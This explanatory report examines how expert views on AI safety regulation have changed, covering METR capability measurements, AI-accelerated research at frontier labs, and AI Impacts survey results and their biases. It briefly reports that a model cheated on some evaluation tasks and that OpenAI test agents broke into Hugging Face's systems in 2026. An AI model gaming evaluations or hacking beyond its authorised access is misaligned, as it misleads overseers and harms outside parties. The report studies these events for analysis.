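# How expert views on AI safety regulation have changed as AI has advanced

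## Who the experts are, what regulation covers, and how fast AI has advanced

AI safety regulation means binding rules that a public authority sets and enforces to limit harm from artificial intelligence. It differs from a voluntary commitment, which a company makes and can withdraw. A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from an AI system, whether a developer adopts it voluntarily or the law requires it. The debate over regulation now centres on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

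Experts have long disagreed about such rules, and the disagreement has shifted as AI systems have improved. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. His statement may be evidence that expert opinion has moved, but it alone doesn't show whether he ever thought otherwise, how many of his colleagues agree, or which rules he would accept.

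### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" covers at least four groups of people, and they know different things.

Researchers who publish in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI, are probably the largest group of experts, and the longest-running surveys cover them. Many work at universities on problems far removed from the most advanced AI systems. They can judge technical claims well, but their training does little to prepare them to judge whether a licensing agency would work.

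Staff at frontier laboratories see unreleased models and internal data. Most AI research happens inside these companies, so outsiders struggle to tell how fast it is accelerating, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded in a post covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. These staff also have a lot of money at stake. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, from September 2026, says they have both the clearest view of AI progress and the strongest incentives to keep racing. Their requests for rules that go against their own financial interest deserve extra weight, but less if the rules would hurt smaller rivals more. That concern is known as regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they govern, for example by imposing costs that only large firms can afford.

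AI safety researchers and advocates study how advanced systems could cause serious harm, or campaign to prevent it. Many entered the field because they were already worried, so their strong support for safeguards is weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind. Their ties to industry vary. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, according to Scripps News, though the companies give it access to their models and free usage.

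Specialists in governance or security, such as lawyers, political scientists and experts on computer intrusion, know about enforcement, treaties and attackers. They often know less about how a model works inside.

Many people belong to more than one group. Evan Hubinger is both a safety researcher and a laboratory employee, since he leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) at Anthropic. Dean Ball works on policy at OpenAI, where he is head of strategic futures. People also move between groups. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving rather than contribute to a race he considered reckless. Even if nobody changes their mind, such a resignation slightly lowers the measured level of concern among laboratory staff and, if the person takes up campaigning, adds a concerned member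 to the advocates.

### What a person may favour

People who want "more regulation" may want many different policies. More safety research restricts nobody. Under a voluntary commitment, a company might promise to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, but no authority can fine it for breaking the promise. Disclosure rules require developers to publish certain facts, such as their safety plans or serious accidents. Independent audits have outsiders check whether those facts are true. Licensing, or pre-release approval, is much stricter than disclosure because a developer must satisfy a regulator before it acts, rather than only having to report.

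The remaining measures limit how fast AI advances or what developers may build. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without necessarily halting it. A pause is a halt to the training or release of more capable models, for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. A ban on superintelligence would forbid AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, but could still allow ordinary AI products.

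Much of the law aimed at frontier developers relies on disclosure. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a January 2026 guide for laboratory staff by Kodama, Chen and Xu of METR, summarises four sets of rules: California's SB 53, the European Union's Code of Practice, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU code is formally voluntary, but it explains how a firm can meet its duties under the EU's AI Act.

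Someone who supports one of these measures does not necessarily support all the weaker ones, because the reasons for each differ. The case for disclosure is that the public lacks information, and a person can accept it while thinking that regulators are too slow or too ill-informed to approve models one at a time. The case for a pause depends on the danger being near and on other developers stopping too. In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause on the grounds that China would not join one, according to Axios. A person could agree with him about a national pause and still support a global one. Survey questions that do not say who else would stop therefore leave respondents to make their own assumptions.

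People who support a stricter measure also do not always support the milder ones below it on the ladder. An advocate of a ban may regard voluntary commitments as a way for companies to put off real rules. A person who distrusts large firms may want a pause but oppose licensing, since licences can protect whoever already holds one. Some proposals have no obvious place on the ladder. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before US legislators, would require firms to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, and a person can support that requirement without wanting the ability used now.

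*Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 open letter, has more than 1,250 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI, Google DeepMind and other firms. According to the Australian magazine Information Age, the letter "begged the US government to slow down AI development", but the passages the magazine quotes are milder. The signatories say that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the frontier. A researcher could agree with both statements and still oppose any slowdown today.

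### How a group's stated opinion moves

Suppose that support for a rule among "AI experts" rises by ten points in five years. Some experts may have changed their minds. The average may also have shifted because people joined or left the group, which statisticians call a composition effect. Or people who already held the view may have started saying so publicly, perhaps because their employers became more permissive or their colleagues spoke first.

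Arithmetic can separate changes of mind from changes of membership, provided that the analyst knows each group's share of the sample and each group's view at both dates. With Σ meaning "add up over all the groups":

change in average = Σ (group's old share × change in group's view) + Σ (group's new view × change in group's share)

The calculation here weights changes in view by the old shares, and changes in share by the new views. The parts also add up to the whole if an analyst uses new shares and old views instead. Using old shares and old views leaves a remainder whenever views and shares change together.

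In an invented example, a survey sample is 70% academics, of whom 30% favour some rule, and 30% laboratory staff, of whom 60% favour it. Overall support is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 39%. Some years later, the organisers draw half the sample from each group, and support within each group has not changed. Overall support is now 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 45%. The opinion part of the formula is zero, so the composition part, 30 × (−0.2) + 60 × 0.2 = 6 points, accounts for the entire rise.

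If academics' support for the rule also rises, from 30% to 40%, the average rises 11 points to 50%. Measuring the change in opinion with the old group shares, and the change in composition with the new views, attributes 7 of those points to opinion and 4 to composition. Reversing the periods attributes 5 to opinion and 6 to composition. Both splits are correct, but opinion is the larger cause in the first and composition in the second, so anyone who reports such a split needs to say which convention they used.

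A bigger problem in practice is that the formula accounts only for shifts between the groups the analyst chose to separate. If worried academics become more willing to answer surveys while relaxed ones stop answering, the figure for academics rises even if nobody has changed their mind. This is a form of nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not.

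Experts who start to voice beliefs they already held can also seem to have changed their minds, because surveys and letters record only what people state. Distinguishing new candour from a real change of view requires evidence from before the apparent change, such as a dated private message, an anonymous survey, or a panel, which is a survey that questions the same people several times. Experts' own recollections also help, although people tend to remember their past views as neater than they were. New signatures on a letter are not enough evidence by themselves, because any of the three causes could have produced them.

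### Capability from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

If experts did change their minds, the obvious candidate for a cause is the progress of the systems themselves. The most-cited measure of that progress comes from METR. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled human typically takes, that an AI model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do many of the tasks against the clock, lets each model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve to the results. An equivalent form of the curve that METR (2026) sets out in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* is

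probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β governs how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. When t equals h the probability is one half. A stricter standard gives a much shorter horizon: if β were 1, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time would be only a quarter of h.

For scale, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of late 2022, managed tasks of about 30 seconds (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The first five rows below come from METR's January 2026 table, published with *Time Horizon 1.1*, an enlarged set of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from METR's March post, and the interval around it comes from Lee. The last row comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. OpenAI makes the GPT models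 and o3, and Anthropic makes the Claude models.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
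| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

The long-term rise in METR's time horizons is hard to dispute. The central estimate grew about ninetyfold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and even the bottom of Opus 4.5's interval is about 25 times the top of GPT-4's. In March 2026, after publishing the January table, METR made a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is small compared with that growth.

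The pace of the rise is less certain. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. For models since 2024, METR found a doubling time of 89 days on the new tasks and 109 days on the old ones, so some of the apparent acceleration depends on which tasks METR included. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the rest are estimates.

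By 2026 the test could no longer measure the newest models precisely. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap too heavily to show how much better Mythos is, and only five of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer. For Opus 4.6, METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon from nearly 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if the cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, but it did not endorse any of these estimates.

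A time horizon does not measure how long a system can work unattended. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, made this the first correction in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, which METR published in January 2026. He added that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at and operating a computer screen than for software tasks. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the human times reflect somebody new to a project, such as a freelance contractor, and that an experienced employee would often be faster. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph that requires only 50% success does not address reliability "at all".

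Data from real work give the sceptics firmer evidence. OpenAI and Google have both released figures on how often their own staff's AI tasks succeed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that tasks with an 80% success rate last about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He puts benchmark-based estimates at 33 and 41 times those lengths. Part of the gap reflects how he made the comparison. His benchmark estimates are extrapolated from a broader capability index, and a specialist may finish a METR task up to ten times faster than METR's paid testers. But a full tenfold correction would still leave a gap of three to four times. I think most of these critics would grant that capability has risen enormously on clean, checkable tasks and by some smaller, poorly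 known amount on ordinary ones.

### AI in AI research, and the incidents of 2026

In 2026 the laboratories began to publish figures on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that it had not reached that point but that AI was already speeding up its work. In its coverage, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The volume of code is a weak measure of progress because it doesn't show who chose the experiments or whether they were worth running.

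OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a new flagship model, on 3 September 2026. On the 6th, in *Research acceleration* (2026), it described how its own laboratory uses AI and claimed to have built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced scientist a few days. The company aims to build a fuller "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that OpenAI's accompanying figure of 3.1 workdays of agent labour measures how much work the company hands to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), not how many researchers those agents could replace. On the 8th, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

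All of these are companies' accounts of themselves. The first substantial outside check came on 5 November, when METR reported on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that the speed-up was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to build a model. Its best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

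That last number deserves caution, partly because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is consistent with METR's exclusion of training compute, because a laboratory spends money on many other things, but it is in tension with the 80% figure. Naam also points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with rivals. Staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, while measured progress only doubled. This gap is a reason not to use self-reports to measure the speed of progress. METR warned that the doubling might hold only for well-specified tasks,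 and that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training.

In the summer of 2026, between the June and September reports, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Others in the industry then disclosed similar incidents, and by November The Indian Express was writing about multiple high-profile hacking incidents involving autonomous agents that year.

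## Repeated surveys of published AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest record of what AI researchers think about the dangers of their field. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She and her colleagues collected the latest answers in December 2024, two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour time horizon, and well before the incidents of 2026. The questions deal mainly with forecasts, worries and research priorities, and the answers show much less about which laws researchers would support.

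### How the surveys work

AI Impacts writes to every researcher who has recently published in selected venues and whose contact details it can find. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added four more, the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

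The 2024 results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for that wave and received 2,052 replies. The response rate was 10%, down from 15% in 2023. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

AI Impacts questions a new set of authors each time, so the series is a repeated cross-section, which can show a change in the average view but not in any individual's. In 2023 the median respondent had spent five years in their main area of AI, according to the preprint on that wave (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). About half of the respondents had therefore started in that area in 2018 or later, at least two years after the first wave. Newcomers could account for much of any change between 2016 and 2023, although in 2023 seniority made little difference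 to how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those asked in 2016 and 2022. The exceptions were some new questions and small edits to the descriptions of particular tasks.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts puts most questions to a random fraction of respondents. It also gives different random groups different wordings of the same question, so any gap between the groups larger than chance must come from the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the preprint, describes how this works for forecasts. Half of the respondents estimate the probability of an event within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half estimate how many years it will take for the probability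 to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fit a smooth curve through each person's three answers, average all the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year may well differ from the one the middle respondent named.

The table gives the main results, with a dash for each missing figure. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The figures for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

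| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Want more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | – | 5% or 10%, by wording | 5% (10% in one wording) | 10% |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
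| Even chance that machines can do all occupations | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

AI Impacts first published the 2022 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence as 2059, and Portfolio still uses that year. Small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved the date to 2060.

### Support for safety research rose early

AI Impacts asks researchers how much more or less society should prioritise AI safety research than it does now. It defines this research as work aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI systems, beyond what improving their capabilities would already achieve. The share of researchers who want more of it rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. Only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ten points either way, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The two later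 increases, of two points each, are too small to distinguish from no change.

A separate survey helps to date the jump. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 took part. 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have more priority, the same share that AI Impacts found in 2022. The paper puts the 2016 figure at 47%, compared with 49% in Grace and colleagues, but the difference hardly affects the comparison.

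Taken at face value, these figures mean that the whole rise had happened by 2019, three years before ChatGPT. But the two surveys described safety differently. Zhang and colleagues presented it as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operators' intentions, which few engineers would oppose, so their description may have attracted some extra support. Even if it added ten points, about half of the rise would still have come before 2019, so rapid progress after 2022 cannot explain a change that was largely over by then.

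Researchers did not have to fear extinction to want more safety research. When Zhang and colleagues repeated AI Impacts' question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, the median respondent gave only a 2% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The median in AI Impacts' surveys was 5% both three years earlier and three years later.

Researchers also came to take one argument about AI's dangers more seriously. AI Impacts showed them a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Both ratings had risen since 2016, but respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other AI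 problems.

A researcher could be among the 72% and still oppose every law described in the previous section, so none of this amounts to support for regulation. Some respondents might also expect to receive research grants themselves.

### The chance of catastrophe

AI Impacts asks about catastrophe in two ways. It asks nearly all respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist one day, and to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It also asks each respondent one of several more direct questions, such as how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

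On the direct question, a small shift in answers doubled the median from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median stays at 5% until half of the respondents give at least 10%, and then it jumps. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, averaging about 47% across the three groups. In 2024 the share was 51%, four or five points above that average.

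Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence 13 years sooner but, on average, gave less weight to an extremely bad long-run outcome. Grace and colleagues found that the share who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. The 14 months between the surveys included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about AI's dangers.

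Optimism weakened earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original paper on the first wave, reported that the median respondent in 2016 gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome. By 2022 the median had fallen to 10%, and it stayed there in 2023.

Researchers' answers vary widely around each of these medians. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania describes a survey from December 2024 with the same median of 10%, in which a quarter of researchers put the chance at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which leaves an outsider with no consensus to defer to. The wide range also makes it misleading to say that "AI researchers" give a 10% chance of extinction, because that implies a shared estimate.

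Far more respondents worried about everyday harms than about extinction, though concern about everyday harms was flat or slightly down. In 2023, 86% said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. In 2024, the figures were 83% and 77%. Portfolio also mentions a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, although people can take a small chance of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about other harms.

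In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came to a large extent, or almost entirely, from misunderstandings of AI research, compared with 59% in 2022. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have had the general public in mind. The answers still show that a researcher can favour more safety work while dismissing much of the public debate about risk.

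### Dates for human-level AI

From 2016 to 2022, the date by which researchers expected high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier. It moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and another five by the end of 2024. Over the whole series, researchers' expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

The jump between 2022 and 2023 is probably the best evidence in the series that individuals changed their minds, because the population of researchers had little time to change in 14 months. AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, but respondents from the new and old venues held similar opinions. The wording of the question made a large difference in 2023, when respondents given fixed probabilities put an even chance 17 years away and those given fixed years put it 34 years away. But even the longer estimate was shorter than the 37 years AI Impacts calculated from both groups together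 in 2022.

Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date came forward by one year on average, though 11 moved later. Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and researchers in the later waves expected 15 of them to take longer than the 2016 respondents had. The share of respondents who said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first fell from 67% in 2016 to 60% in 2023.

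In the 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do all tasks by 2042 but all occupations only by 2098. These answers seem inconsistent because an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should beat them at every job. The gap between the two dates was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes a similar inconsistency. In 2023 the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions two years after high-level machine intelligence arrived. Mowshowitz replies that a machine that does everything better than people, and by different means, is already vastly better on the day it arrives. He also argues that the probabilities respondents gave for what AI systems will be like in 2043 can't be reconciled with one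 another.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates for tasks and occupations differ so much, but their preprint lists some possible reasons. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that no major disruption holds back science. Before the question about occupations, respondents consider several specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may make full automation seem harder. Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupations", or may estimate when employers will adopt the machines, even though the question covers only what is feasible.

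These explanations are plausible, but they support much of Mowshowitz's point. If a change of wording can move the date by half a century, neither 2042 nor 2098 reflects a settled belief among researchers. Trends in answers to the same wording are more reliable, because whatever distorts the answers probably does so in a similar way each time. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, so the claim that researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner still holds. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later.

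Views on recursive self-improvement changed little. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that, once AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, exactly half of respondents chose "about even" or higher, and the median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was about an even chance.

### Faster or slower progress

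The survey question closest to asking about policy first appeared in 2023. AI Impacts asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally", which rules out the usual objection to slowing down, that a rival would carry on.

| Preferred rate of progress | 2023 | 2024 |
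|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% | about 25% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster (somewhat or much) | 39% | 34% |

The more exact 2023 figures in circulation, 38.4% for faster and 34.7% for slower, agree with the answers Grace and colleagues published. For 2024, Portfolio gives a total of 34% for slower progress, and subtracting the 9% leaves about 25% for "somewhat slower". Its three main shares add up to only 97%, and differences of a point or two may not be meaningful.

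In 2023, slightly more researchers wanted faster progress than wanted slower progress. A year later the two groups were equal in size, because support for faster progress had fallen while total support for slower progress had stayed about the same. Among those who favoured slower progress, the share wanting it much slower had nearly doubled from a low base.

In 2024, 72% of researchers wanted more safety research, while 34% wanted slower AI progress. At least 38% therefore wanted more safety research without slower progress. The true share is probably higher, since it is unlikely that everyone who wanted slower progress also wanted more safety research.

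The question also doesn't directly measure support for a pause or for laws that control the pace of AI progress. A respondent might feel more hopeful if progress were slower but doubt that any government could slow it without making matters worse. Another might want progress to continue at its current speed under strict licensing.

### Who replies and who doesn't

Most of the argument over these surveys concerns nonresponse bias, especially whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts got no answer from 85% of the people it invited in 2023 and 90% in 2024. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results, raised this problem and questioned whether the survey was worth its cost, which they put at $138,000 in payments to participants alone. They proposed inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 people and paying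 them much more, such as $100 each.

Grace answers many such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She considers a 15% response rate normal for such a large survey. She cites Hamilton (2003), which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but based on that analysis she would expect about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. She also notes that another recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%. AI Impacts pays respondents and sends many reminders to reduce nonresponse bias. The 2016 survey had a somewhat higher response rate and produced the same median for extremely bad outcomes.

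Her other replies address whether worried people were overrepresented in the sample. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit at the questions on extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest, which limits how many could be committed safety researchers. Among respondents who had thought about those impacts only a little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment in 2023 was also 5%.

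AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. They expected high-level machine intelligence sooner and gave higher chances of catastrophe, so their lower response rate makes the published timelines slightly too late and the published chances of catastrophe slightly too low.

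These checks make it unlikely that the 5% median in 2023 resulted from alarmed researchers being overrepresented. They are less useful for testing the opposite worry, that dismissive researchers refuse to take part, because an analysis of respondents cannot show the views of people who never answered. Grace knows of a few such refusals and mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting they could account for about 10% of non-respondents. Even then, she expects the effect to be small.

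She is right about the level of concern, but the doubling of the median in 2024 might disappear if non-respondents were counted. Suppose a tenth of those who did not reply in 2024 stayed away because they thought talk of AI risk was nonsense, and all of them would have put the chance of catastrophe below 10%. They would make up about 9% of everyone invited. If the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share of everyone invited giving at least 10% would be 0.51 × 0.91, or about 46%, and the median would drop back below 10%.

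A more general calculation shows how much bias it would take to overturn a result. Let s be the share of respondents who hold some view, and let r be how many times more likely people with that view are to reply than people without it. Then

true share = s / (s + r(1 − s))

In 2024, the figure for safety research was 72%. The true share would be below half only if supporters of safety research were more than about 2.6 times as likely as other researchers to fill in a vaguely worded survey about AI progress. That seems unlikely, though nobody has measured the difference in response rates.

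A constant bias largely cancels out when comparing two survey waves, so only a change in the bias could produce a false trend. The rise in support for safety research from 49% to 68% between 2016 and 2022 would be an illusion only if r had more than doubled. The share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to catastrophe rose from about 47% to 51% between 2023 and 2024, and an increase in r of about a fifth would be enough to explain that. The response rate fell by a third over the same period, so a shift of that size is plausible. The evidence for the earlier rise is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the later one.

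The 2024 shift may not be due entirely to who replied. If worried people in general had become more likely to reply, concern about deepfakes and manipulation should also have risen, but it fell slightly. A rise in r of a fifth would also increase the share wanting much slower progress only from 5% to about 6%, well short of 9%. A small group of very worried researchers may have become especially keen to answer, or a small group of researchers may have become very worried, but the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

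The commenter's alternative design would leave less room for bias. If 35% of 4,000 invited researchers replied, AI Impacts would have 1,400 answers for $140,000. That is nearly as many answers as it analysed in 2024, for about the sum the commenter calculated for 2023. The results would be no more precise, but the share of invited researchers who didn't reply would fall from 90% to 65%. Nobody knows whether $100 would persuade that many people to reply.

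### The missing frontier staff

According to Portfolio, Grace's team also thinks that the 2024 results probably under-represent researchers at frontier AI companies, because those companies have published less and less at the six venues. A higher response rate would not fix this, since AI Impacts invites only people on its list.

The gap in coverage also affects the trend. A laboratory researcher who published at NeurIPS in 2015 could have been in the first wave, and might have dropped out of the surveyed population by 2024 because their employer had stopped publishing. Such changes in who is surveyed could push the average either way. Frontier staff see unreleased models, which may lead them to expect human-level AI sooner than academics do. It is harder to guess whether they consider catastrophe more or less likely, because the companies employ many people who joined to work on safety and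 many others who joined because they were optimistic. A survey of published authors could have recorded no change in 2024 while opinion inside the laboratories moved a long way, or the reverse.

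## Single surveys that asked about rules and pace

In a survey taken in mid-2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT, 41% of respondents agreed that governments should regulate the branch of AI they all worked in. In 2023 news sites reported the result more broadly, saying that only 41% of researchers thought governments should regulate AI.

### Where the 41% came from

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that studies how computers can handle human language. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked NLP researchers whether they agreed that "The development and deployment of NLP systems should be regulated by governments". Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, and 41% agreed or weakly agreed.

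The claim became broader as others repeated it. Most of the press learned of the survey from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), an annual digest of AI statistics. Fox News explained that researchers from three universities had run the survey and that Stanford had only highlighted it. The headline of Bove (2023), *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, credited the results to "a new Stanford report". Futurism described the respondents as NLP researchers but reported that they rejected the regulation of AI, rather than of NLP systems. Improve the News made the same change and called the respondents only "researchers".

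The first of those changes could matter because an NLP researcher in mid-2022 could just as well have been thinking of translation software as of language models, and a person can doubt that translation software needs a regulator while wanting one for frontier AI. The change may look harmless today because the best-known AI products are language models.

The sample was also small and self-selected. Michael and colleagues advertised the survey on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference. They counted only the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. About 73% of the respondents worked in academia. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association, while researchers in China made up 3% of respondents and 9% of members.

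The 41% excludes respondents who called the question ill-posed, felt they knew too little to judge, or preferred not to say. Such answers made up less than 20% of the total on every question, so the share of all respondents who favoured regulation was between 33% and 41%.

Michael and colleagues meant the statement to be weak enough that anyone who wanted any regulation could agree with it. But many respondents asked whether it covered development or only deployment, which uses it applied to, and whether general laws on data privacy or energy use counted. A researcher who supported privacy law but opposed special rules for language software could have answered either way. The organisers concluded only that their colleagues were sceptical of government regulation in general, and even that depends on how many people took "regulated" to mean new rules for their own field.

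Many of these researchers expressed concern about AI in their other answers. Of those surveyed, 59% thought it unethical to build and release a system that people could easily use to cause harm, a larger share than wanted a government to set limits on what developers release. 74% said private firms had too much influence over the field, and 36% found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

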